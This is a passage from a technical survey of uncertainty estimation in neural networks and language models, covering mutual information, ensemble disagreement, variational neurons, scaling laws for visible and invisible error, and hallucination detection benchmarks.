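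The same argument applies to variational neurons, because their KL penalty is part of the loss for every training example. Take the earlier problem of estimating a quantity from n measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Let a single neuron output its state z as the estimate, with a loss of ½(z − y)² for each measurement y and a prior standard deviation of 1. The part of the average loss that depends on σ is

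½σ² + β(½σ² − ln σ)

which is smallest at σ = √(β/(1 + β)). For β = 0.1, this gives 0.30 for 100 measurements and also for 10,000. If the penalty is instead counted once for the whole dataset, as it is for a distribution over weights, the best value with β = 1 is σ = 1/√(n + 1), very close to the 1/√n of the exact posterior.

Noise inside a network can still represent uncertainty about weights if it has the right form. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) concerns weights with normal distributions. If independent weights have means m_j and variances v_j, their combined output for inputs h_j is normal, with mean Σ m_j h_j and variance Σ v_j h_j². Software can sample this output directly instead of sampling every weight. But in a variational neuron, σ is a separately learned function of the input and need not correspond to any set of weight variances.

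A different approach ties the noise to the training data. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) run training examples through a trained network and store the inputs to its activation functions. They then give each activation a variance that is small near the stored values and grows with distance from them. The average activation stays the same, so the network's ordinary prediction does too. This links the noise to missing data more clearly than Ruffenach's objective does. But distance from the training data is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and how quickly the variance grows depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

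A more cautious label than "epistemic uncertainty" would suit the variational-neuron measures. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, train image networks whose units switch randomly between two activation functions. They use the variance across passes as their score, call it combined predictive uncertainty, and do not claim to separate the epistemic part.

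Even without a theoretical justification, the scores could be useful if they were higher where the model was wrong. Ruffenach does not test this. It would be difficult to test on stories, because his best model's top token matched the story's actual next token only 24% of the time, and many of the mismatches were probably acceptable alternatives.

The closest precedent is only modestly encouraging. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a network to classify images of clothing. The network converts each image into a normal distribution over a small internal code, samples codes from it and averages the resulting predictions. During training, a KL penalty pulls this distribution towards a learned prior. The entropy of the network's predictions detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary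 network. The KL divergence itself reached only 84.7%. Alemi and colleagues find this unsurprising, since training would already have used any clear sign of an error to improve the predictions.

The KL divergence was more useful for recognising unfamiliar images. It distinguished handwritten digits from clothing with an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 73.2% for the ordinary network's entropy. Flattening the ordinary network's probabilities before computing entropy raised the AUROC to 88.9%, which closed much of the gap without any internal noise. Ruffenach's neurons produce a similar KL divergence for every token, but he reports only its average for each layer.

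## Uncertainty that all passes share

Passes can agree because the model has learned the right answer or because they all make the same mistake. Suppose half the passes on "Vänern is the largest lake in" give "Norway" a probability of 0.99 and "Sweden" 0.01, while the other half give them 0.98 and 0.02:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| MI | 0.0009 nats |
| Summed variance | 0.00005 |
| Flip rate | 0% |
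| Average loss on "Sweden" | 4.26 nats |

A loss of 4.26 nats means the passes give the right token a probability of only about 1.4%, yet all three measures are close to zero.

Even separately developed models often share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote result alone would be weak evidence of shared mistakes, because weaker models can outvote the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if the questions have four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore gives little support to the paper's claim that the models have knowledge that voting fails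 to recover.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a test with three wrong options per question, random choices among those options would agree a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Passes through one network have far more in common than any of these pairs.

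### The visible and invisible parts of the error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues asked in November 2026 how much of a language model's error an ensemble's disagreement can reveal. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the reducible loss, which is the average loss minus the irreducible loss E. Even a perfect predictor would have loss E, because text allows several continuations. The reducible loss equals the average KL divergence from the true next-token distribution to the model's.

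They then combine the members by averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities:

q_G(v) = (1/Z) exp[(1/M) Σ_m ln p^(m)(v)]

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

−ln q_G(v) = (1/M) Σ_m [−ln p^(m)(v)] + ln Z

The loss of this pooled prediction is therefore lower than the members' average loss by −ln Z, whichever token comes next. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this reduction the geometric spread. It is zero when all members agree, and computing it doesn't require knowing the next token. With the ordinary mean prediction, the reduction depends on which token comes next.

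With L̄ for the members' average loss and L_G for the loss of the pooled prediction, the reducible loss has two parts:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_G) + (L_G − E)

The first part is visible as disagreement among the members. The second is the error that remains after pooling, which cannot be detected from the members' predictions. In the Vänern example, pooling lowers the loss from 4.2586 to 4.2577 nats, so only 0.02% of the error is visible as disagreement.

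MI also misses ignorance that all passes share. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the passes, and subtracting the second term can remove this ignorance, as when every pass is evenly split between "Sweden" and "Norway". If every pass is confidently wrong in the same way, the error appears in neither term.

Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that ignored the text and always predicted each token's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, because a token with a predicted probability of 5% would occur 5% of the time. Copies of this model would agree exactly, yet they would miss everything the text reveals about the next token.

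The problem was known before large language models. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) points out that ensemble members usually belong to the same class of model, so their disagreement doesn't reflect errors that the whole class makes. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show that members can share an error even when the class includes the right answer. They trained ten networks on a curve that varied rapidly in one region, where the data had almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, kept the networks from learning the curve there. The networks still agreed closely, and the shared error inflated their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty.

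### How both parts change with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the two parts in several families of language models. Models within each Pythia, DataDecide or Delphi ensemble differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations. The researchers also trained small models that predict text one byte at a time. They tested all the models on web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data.

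Both parts shrank approximately as a power of the number of parameters, N. An exponent of 0.2 means that the quantity is proportional to N^−0.2:

| Family | Parameters | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 |
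| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Byte-level models | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 |

In the Delphi family, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by 37% and the uncertainty that all passes share by 53%. The fitted exponents are rough, especially for Pythia, where the fit uses only three sizes. Adding two smaller sizes lowers the exponent for disagreement from 0.200 to 0.138. MI shrinks at similar rates, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.19 in the public families.

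The visible share of the reducible loss grows because the invisible part falls faster. It rose from 5.3% to 11.8% across the DataDecide models trained on C4, and from 9.3% to 14.4% across the Delphi models. Even in the largest Delphi ensemble, about 86% of the reducible loss was invisible.

These shares depend on the irreducible loss, which is unknown. It cannot exceed the loss of the best model tested, 0.334 nats per byte. The percentages above assume that it equals this limit, so they are high estimates. At 0.260 nats per byte, the lowest value that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible, the share for the largest Delphi ensemble would be 8.7%. The share would still grow with size, but if the irreducible loss were below about 0.20, the share for Delphi would shrink with size instead. The measurements of disagreement do not depend on the irreducible loss.

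In the byte-level models, disagreement changed surprisingly little after the first 25 bytes of training text per parameter, although training continued to 400 bytes per parameter. This casts doubt on the idea that disagreement measures what more data would teach a model. Most of the remaining disagreement apparently came from the random seed rather than a shortage of data.

Disagreement that reveals only a small share of the error can still be useful if it is larger where the total error is larger. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions in place of the unknown true distribution. In the largest ensembles of four public model families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error between contexts, while the entropy of one model explained 10% to 27%. For the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The highest figure,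 54%, is for Qwen, where the stronger model came from the same family. Any mistakes it shared with the smaller models would not have counted as errors.

### Shared training reduces disagreement

Training several models from scratch is expensive, so developers may train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their byte-level models. If b/T is the fraction of training that two models share, the fraction of disagreement lost compared with independent training is approximately

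0.857 (b/T)^0.445

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement between models. Sharing 90% would remove about 82%, but this is an extrapolation, because the latest branch tested came after 62.5% of training.

LoRA adapters disagreed even less. Pairs of adapters trained from that latest branching point retained only 9% to 18% of the disagreement between independent models, compared with 25% to 38% for pairs in which all the weights continued training. The pooled adapters also predicted worse than a single model that had continued training in full, so their closer agreement did not reflect greater knowledge.

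Passes made with dropout or added noise share even more, because they have the entire training run in common. The formula for branching does not apply to them, since noise creates its own disagreement, which the user can make as large as desired. But the split into visible and invisible parts holds for any set of predictions, and it implies that the pooled passes have recovered some of the noise-free model's error only if they predict better than that model. Suppose that noise raises the average loss of the passes to 0.05 nats above that of the noise-free model, and that pooling the passes lowers it by 0.05 nats. The disagreement then equals the loss added by the noise, and none of the original model's error has become visible.

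Training models to disagree has a similar drawback. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a branch for differing from its parent, and disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the individual models' predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra benefit from pooling them.

### Resampling the training data

Models trained on the same examples also share whatever is unusual about that dataset. The bootstrap includes this source of uncertainty by training a new model for each random weighting of the examples, as if someone had collected a slightly different dataset each time.

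Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect this procedure to MI. They prove that, with n training examples and a posterior that concentrates on the true model,

MI ≈ (1/2n) Σ_k σ_k² / p_k

where p_k is the true probability of outcome k and σ_k²/n is the variance of its estimated probability. This is the earlier weighted sum of variances, but here the variance has a frequentist meaning: how much the prediction would change if researchers collected another dataset of the same size. MI halves when the amount of data doubles. Jain and Bates also prove that the MI between bootstrapped models approaches the Bayesian MI as n grows.

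They then split the bootstrap estimate in two. Let p_D,s be the prediction after training on reweighted dataset D with seed s, p̄_D its average over seeds, and p̄ the average over both. Then

MI = {H(p̄) − E_D[H(p̄_D)]} + E_D{H(p̄_D) − E_s[H(p_D,s)]}

The first part is disagreement between datasets after averaging over seeds. The second is disagreement between seeds on the same dataset, which an ordinary ensemble measures.

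In three image-classification tasks and one news-article task, the part of the bootstrap total due to data was 21% to 55% as large as the part due to seeds. The MI of an ordinary ensemble was 83% to 94% as large as the seed part, and the rank correlation between the two across test examples was 0.87 to 0.96. By these figures, an ordinary ensemble captured very roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap total. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct for large datasets.

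The proof supports this less than it seems to, because it assumes that training always finds the best-fitting weights. If that were true, the seed would make no difference and the second part would be zero. In the experiments, the seed matters most, so the proof's conditions don't hold there. Jain and Bates acknowledge that some of their assumptions can be unrealistic for neural networks.

Jain and Bates also compared Monte Carlo dropout with an approximate bootstrap on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The dropout estimates were about ten times larger. They suggest that the bootstrap estimates were too low because they came from a single trained network and so missed the effect of the seed. But the dropout passes also came from a single trained network, so the choice of dropout rate is at least as likely to explain the difference.

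Bootstrapping does not reveal errors that persist whichever dataset a model is trained on. Jain and Bates assume that the model class contains the true distribution, which rules out one source of such errors. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variation in their toy problem by training on 20 fresh datasets with ten seeds each. The bootstrap underestimated this variation, and even the full variation did not include the error common to all the networks.

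Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. The geometric spread is a lower bound on the average reducible loss of the individual members, because the part of that loss it misses cannot be negative. It is not a lower bound on the error of the averaged prediction, which can be much smaller. If the spread comes from added noise, it is not a lower bound on the error of the noise-free model either.

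### Does disagreement collapse in large models?

Kirsch argues that disagreement between large networks can be misleadingly low because each network already acts like an ensemble. He starts with an ensemble of ensembles, in which each member is a group of k networks whose predictions are averaged. Averaging independent networks divides the variance of their predictions by k, so the MI between groups of four is about a quarter of the MI between single networks. As k grows without limit, the groups' predictions converge and MI approaches zero.

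The disagreement between individual networks has not gone away. By the chain rule,

MI between all networks = MI between groups + average MI within groups

and comparing only the groups' averages leaves out the last term. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The MI between groups on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training images, fell steadily. It also became slightly less effective at distinguishing those photographs from familiar images.

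He hypothesizes that a wide network similarly averages over many internal sub-networks. In ensembles of ten networks that classified handwritten digits, MI fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. MI still ranked unfamiliar images, which were pictures of clothing, above digits, and it became slightly better at distinguishing the two.

Kirsch then tried to recover an ensemble from a single wide network. He trained ten masks, each selecting a different subset of its weights, and the resulting sub-networks had nearly as much MI as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis, but the training procedure rewarded the masks for being different, which accounts for some of the disagreement. For larger image models, Kirsch used predictions from different parts of each image as ensemble members, with mixed results. He acknowledges that none of this proves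 that internal averaging causes the collapse, and he did not test language models.

The scaling results suggest that disagreement falls much more slowly in language models. If a model ten times larger averaged ten times as many independent sub-networks, disagreement would fall by about 90%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it fell by only 17% to 37%. Internal averaging may still contribute to this decline, but any sub-networks would have to be far from independent.

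Disagreement falls as models grow in both studies, but the fall means something different in each. Kirsch's digit classifiers became no more accurate as they grew, so their lower MI seems to underestimate their uncertainty. The language models did improve with size, and their invisible error fell faster than their disagreement, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the error. Extrapolated to a Delphi model with a trillion parameters, 100 times the size of the largest one tested, the fitted laws give a share of about 20%.

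### When several answers are right

Disagreement is a more reliable sign of error when a question has only one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's. Answers that mean the same thing count as one. If only one answer is right, this divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer.

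High entropy then guarantees a minimum error, because no answer, including the right one, can have a very high probability when probability is spread out. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.5 nats means that neither has a probability above about 80%, so the divergence is at least 0.22 nats. High MI gives the same guarantee for the mean prediction, because MI cannot exceed the mean prediction's entropy.

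The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prediction can have an entropy of 0.74 nats and still give the right token a probability of 0.95, so that the divergence is only 0.05 nats.

Low entropy gives no such certainty, because the model may be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss cannot make that kind of mistake very often. Let δ be an entropy threshold, γ the lowest probability that the top answer can have below that threshold, and L̄ the model's average loss. Tomov and colleagues prove that

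Pr(KL ≤ −ln γ | H ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L̄ / [−ln(1 − γ) · Pr(H ≤ δ)]

For a threshold of 0.2 nats, γ is about 0.95. If the average loss is 0.3 nats and 80% of predictions fall below the threshold, at least 87% of those predictions have a divergence of at most about 0.05 nats. The other 13% could all be confident mistakes like the one about Vänern.

This result extends to low MI only if the individual passes are accurate on average. If every pass split its probability evenly between a right and a wrong answer, MI would be zero despite a divergence of 0.69 nats.

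These guarantees no longer hold when a question can have several right answers. A model's distribution over K answers may match the true distribution exactly, or the true distribution may put all its probability on the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability, in which case the divergence is at least ln K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them.

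MI has the same problem. Passes can disagree while their average matches the true distribution exactly, as in the earlier example of "a" and "the" after "Vänern is ___". The disagreement reflects errors in the individual passes, but averaging removes them.

Tomov and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and counted how often Wikipedia states each answer. For a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so they took the true probabilities to be 35%, 36% and 29%. TriviaQA provided questions with one right answer.

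They calculated MI from three different models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The results show how often a score correctly identified which of two questions had the larger divergence, with 50% expected from guessing:

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |
| Semantic entropy | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |

On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores were lower where the divergence was larger, when they should have been higher. This makes sense because a confident prediction is bound to be far from a widely spread true distribution.

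A model can have a large divergence on these questions and still answer correctly. For example, if it gave "heat" a probability of 98% and the other two components 1% each, its divergence would be 1.9 nats, but its answer would almost always be correct. The test measures whether a model reproduces the frequencies in Wikipedia, which is more than most users need. It also compares different models, so it doesn't show how repeated passes through one model would perform.

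MI may still be useful on ordinary text, even though many positions have several acceptable next tokens, because disagreement tracked error on web text in the scaling study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. However, they predicted the average error of the individual members, which includes the members' disagreement by definition. The theory of Tomov and colleagues concerns the error of the mean prediction, from which averaging has already removed some or all of that disagreement. A system that answers from the mean prediction therefore has less to gain from MI on ambiguous text than the scaling results suggest.

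## Do the measures find a language model's errors?

Disagreement between passes doesn't reveal errors that all passes share, and strong noise can create disagreement where the model was right. Only tests against known answers can show how much these problems matter. Most such tests on language models use mutual information (MI) or a related score. The most important baseline is the entropy or log-probability from one ordinary run, which requires no extra passes.

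### Ranking errors and estimating probabilities

Suppose a model answers five questions with these uncertainty scores:

| Score | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Another test is to discard the most uncertain answers and measure the accuracy of the rest. Here, discarding two raises accuracy from 60% to 67%.

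Accuracy after discarding depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B solves 25.6% of the MATH500 competition problems, so even a perfect uncertainty score could not raise its accuracy on the retained half above 51.2%. AUROC has no such ceiling, but a score can do well on it just by separating easy questions from hard ones. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 mathematics questions into eleven levels by how often another model failed them in ten attempts. TokUR's scores still distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than chance within each level, but generally less well on harder questions.

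Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual accuracy, which AUROC doesn't measure. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because every answer gets the same score. A model that reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 100% but is badly calibrated. MI is not a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it until someone uses labelled examples to convert it into a chance of error.

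### Mathematical reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested TokUR, with two perturbed passes over each solution, on 1,300 school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), the 500 problems of MATH500 and 5,000 harder problems from a collection called DeepScaleR. They computed MI, the average entropy of the two passes (aleatoric uncertainty) and the entropy of their mean prediction (total uncertainty), and added up each score over the solution. The table compares these with the summed log-probability of the solution in one ordinary run:

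| AUROC (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| MI | 71.8 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 75.0 | 80.6 | 83.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 75.1 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| Log-probability, one run | 73.7 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| MI | 78.3 | 82.9 | 84.9 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 81.0 | 82.4 | 85.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 81.0 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
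| Log-probability, one run | 80.0 | 81.4 | 84.6 |

Mutual information takes two extra passes over every solution, yet it beats the single run by only 0.2 to 1.5 points on the two harder sets and loses to it by almost two points on school arithmetic.

The paper's main comparison makes the advantage look much larger because it sums TokUR's scores over tokens but averages the log-probabilities. For the smaller model, averaging lowers the baseline on MATH500 from 79.4% to 55.4%. As with MI, most of that gap comes from length.

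For the entropy of one ordinary run, Zhang and colleagues report only the average per token. Averaging the other scores in the same way allows a direct comparison for the smaller model:

| AUROC (%), scores averaged per token | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 66.0 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 70.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| Entropy, one run | 71.2 | 57.1 | 56.1 |

In this form, MI scores about five and six points higher than single-run entropy on the harder sets and five points lower on school arithmetic. But on the harder sets, all scores in this form are far below the summed scores, so there is no reason to use it to find errors there.

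The last two rows are almost identical, as expected when the noise is weak. Summed aleatoric uncertainty should therefore be a good stand-in for the summed entropy of a single run. It beats summed MI in five of the six comparisons for Llama models and in all six for Qwen2.5 models, where it leads by about 3 to 8 points. Adding MI to it, which gives total uncertainty, hardly changes the Llama results and slightly lowers the Qwen ones. On these problems, the spread within each pass already contained most of the useful information.

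The results outside mathematics are mixed. On three kinds of logic puzzle, MI and aleatoric uncertainty were within four points of each other for Qwen2.5-3B. On FactScore, a test that breaks generated text into individual facts, 52.4% of the model's facts were correct. Keeping the half of the responses with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 61.5%, but keeping the half with the lowest MI lowered it to 45.3%.

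### Choosing among candidate answers

MI did better when Zhang and colleagues used it to choose among several sampled solutions to the same problem. They kept the 10% of solutions with the best scores, averaged over tokens, and took the most common final answer among them. With 16 solutions per problem, the accuracy was:

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 8B | MATH500, 1B | MATH500, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
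| Log-probability | 47.1 | 86.7 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 50.2 | 87.4 | 27.1 | 51.2 |
| MI | 50.4 | 88.1 | 28.3 | 52.4 |
| Log-probability, 32 solutions | 50.5 | 89.2 | 29.3 | 55.2 |

MI ranks first among the three scores every time, but it leads aleatoric uncertainty by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. MI may be well suited to comparing solutions to one problem because the problem's difficulty is the same for all of them.

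The last row shows the results of using the extra computation to write twice as many solutions and choosing among them by ordinary log-probability. This worked at least as well as using it for MI in all four cases. The two methods don't take quite comparable amounts of time, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished solution at once but has to write a new one token by token. Even so, extra passes for MI should be compared with extra attempts at the problem, which were a good use of the time here.

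### Noise injection and sampled answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues did not compute MI. They sampled ten answers to each question, counted how often each final answer occurred and computed the entropy of those frequencies. They then did the same with noise in the model's activations. A question counted as an error if the most common of the ten answers was wrong. The averages over six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters are:

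| AUROC (%) | Without noise | With noise | Gain for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 69.7 | 74.4 | 2.1 to 6.7 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 69.9 | 71.9 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 75.2 | 76.3 | 0.0 to 1.9 |

These gains require almost no extra computation for a system that already samples ten answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that arithmetic benefits more because the model reasons over many steps, so the effects of the noise accumulate.

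The comparison slightly favours noise, because its strength was tuned on validation questions while the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, stayed at 0.5. A higher temperature would also make the answers more varied. In a test that varied both settings on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought little further improvement, but adding noise at 0.8 did help. Noise therefore seems to contribute something that a higher temperature doesn't, at least for that model and task.

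It is less clear that this contribution is epistemic uncertainty. With Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt raised AUROC from 70.7% to 72.1% on common-sense questions and from 77.4% to 78.3% on trivia. Noise raised it to 72.8% and 78.5%. Shuffling thus had a similar effect, even though it adds no noise to the model's weights or activations. Noise was much better only on arithmetic.

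In one test, the choice of score also mattered more than the noise. On trivia with Llama-2-7B, a score based on the probabilities of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 79.3% without noise, while the entropy of the answer frequencies had 75.1% with noise. All of these baselines used ten answers, so the results don't show how they compare with the entropy of a single run, which would take about a tenth of the computation.

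### LoRA ensembles on multiple-choice questions

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2025) computed MI across five adapters on one Mistral-7B model. They fine-tuned the adapters on common-sense questions and tested them on new questions of the same kind and on exam questions in science and social science. Each question has one right option, so one pass per adapter gives a probability for every option.

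The adapters predicted best after about three epochs and then overfitted. By the sixth epoch, their loss and calibration error had risen because they had become too confident in their wrong answers. But on the common-sense questions, MI was close to zero for most right answers and high for almost all wrong ones. The adapters had become overconfident in different wrong options, so their disagreement made the errors easier to find even though calibration had worsened.

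The science questions show the opposite problem. Many wrong answers had high entropy but low MI, even after ten epochs. Balabanov and Linander call such questions "known-uncertain", their label for noise in the data or limits of the model. An exam question with one right option has little noise, so it is more likely that all five adapters lacked the same knowledge. A filter based on entropy would catch many of these errors, which one based on MI would miss.

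The histograms show these tendencies clearly, but they don't measure how much MI adds beyond the entropy of a single adapter. Computing MI takes four more fine-tuning runs and four more passes per question.

### Disagreement among experts in one model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. One ordinary run therefore produces outputs from several networks. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, tested whether these outputs reveal false statements. They used OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and a Gemma 4 model with 128. Both select eight experts per token.

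They measured agreement by the cosine similarity of the selected experts' outputs, which is high when the output vectors point in similar directions. They also trained a small classifier, InnerExpert, on this and other internal signals. The test covered five sets of questions, including 365 about events in the first half of 2026, and another language model judged which parts of the answers were false:

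| AUROC (%), average of five question sets | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, answers | Gemma 4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of experts' outputs | 39.7 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 43.7 |
| Entropy, one run | 38.1 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Semantic entropy, five sampled answers | 77.0 | – | 58.4 | – |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without expert signals | 85.1 | – | 90.1 | – |
| InnerExpert | 88.2 | 73.6 | 91.2 | 75.3 |

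An AUROC below 50% means that a score was usually lower for false answers than for true ones. The similarity score's AUROC was below 50% for OLMoE's answers and well above it for Gemma 4's, so its relation to errors reversed between the two models. Without labelled examples, a user could not tell whether a high score suggested a true answer or a false one. For individual tokens, the score's AUROC was within about six points of the 50% expected by chance on both models.

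Single-run entropy was also unreliable, since it ranked OLMoE's answers in the wrong order. The trained detectors did much better, and HaluNet came close to InnerExpert without using expert signals. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on labelled answers, and less of it from the expert signals. InnerExpert needs only one run, but extracting and classifying the signals makes generation take about three times as long.

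Disagreement among experts is also less closely related to MI than the name implies. MI measures disagreement among passes, each of which gives a complete prediction of the next token, while each expert contributes one part of a sum. Training encourages the experts to do different jobs, so their outputs can differ even when the prediction is certain.

### Letting mutual information guide a choice

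MI can also decide what a system does next. In the search for better solutions to mathematical problems by Riaz and colleagues, programs earned a bonus when five adapters disagreed on them. The best scores, where higher is better, were:

| Problem | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 |
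| Packing 26 circles into a square | 2.6302 | 2.6359 |
| Erdős minimum-overlap problem | 2.6174 | 2.6167 |

Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the differences. The full method also includes the penalty that keeps the adapters different, and without it the best circle-packing score fell back to 2.6302. So the penalty matters, but it may help by making the programs more varied, even without a bonus for MI. The obvious control would be a bonus based on the entropy of one adapter, which would also avoid scoring every program five times.

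They also used MI to save computation by cutting a program's reasoning short when the adapters agreed. In circle packing, the full method reached the baseline's best score with 25% fewer tokens. But in the second autocorrelation problem, cutting the reasoning short lowered the best score by 0.0148, almost five times the gain in the table, so they switched it off. They found no way to predict on which problems it would hurt the results.

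Sengupta and colleagues' distillation method skips training updates when MI is unusually high for the teacher but not for the student. With their own training loss, skipping these updates improved all five students tested, by an average of 1.3 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. With the standard loss, KL(teacher ‖ student), it made all five worse, by an average of 1.0 point. If high MI simply identified bad teacher outputs, skipping those updates should have helped with either loss.

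A more direct check was also inconclusive. A language model graded the teacher's factual accuracy at 25.2 out of 100 where the method would skip and 28.6 elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and a second comparison gave p = 0.26, so Sengupta and colleagues do not claim that the method selects the teacher's less factual outputs.

They expect only a small loss from replacing MI with single-run entropy to save training time, but all their reported results use MI, so the size of any loss is unknown. Skipping the same number of batches at random would be another useful comparison, especially since the best settings skipped roughly 50% to 70% of batches.

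### When disagreement equals error

The tests so far measure whether a score is higher for individual errors. Disagreement might also be used to estimate a model's error rate over a whole dataset without labelled answers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure.) The share of new images on which the two networks disagreed was close to their average error rate.

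They proved that the two rates are equal if the ensemble's votes are calibrated. Let s_v(x) be the share of ensemble members whose top prediction for input x is v, and let y be the right answer. Two members drawn at random both choose v with probability s_v(x)², so

disagreement rate = 1 − E[Σ_v s_v(x)²]

where E is the average over the dataset. A random member is right with probability s_y(x), so

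error rate = 1 − E[s_y(x)] = 1 − E[Σ_v s_v(x) 1[y = v]]

Calibration here means that, among options that receive a share q of the votes, a fraction q are right. On average, the indicator 1[y = v] then equals s_v(x), which makes the two expressions identical.

For example, suppose the members split 90% to 10% between two answers on each of many questions. Two random members then disagree on 18% of the questions. If the votes are calibrated, the majority answer is right on 90% of the questions, and 10% of members are wrong on each of those. On the other 10% of questions, the minority answer is right and 90% of members are wrong. The members' average error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, the same as their disagreement rate.

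If the majority were right on only 70% of these questions, the average error would be 34%, but the disagreement rate would still be 18%. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates can't differ by more than the calibration error of the votes, suitably defined.

Andreas Kirsch and Yarin Gal objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) that this condition is as hard to check as the error itself. Measuring calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly. They also found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, for instance on unfamiliar data. An estimate of error without labels is therefore least trustworthy on the data where it would be most useful.

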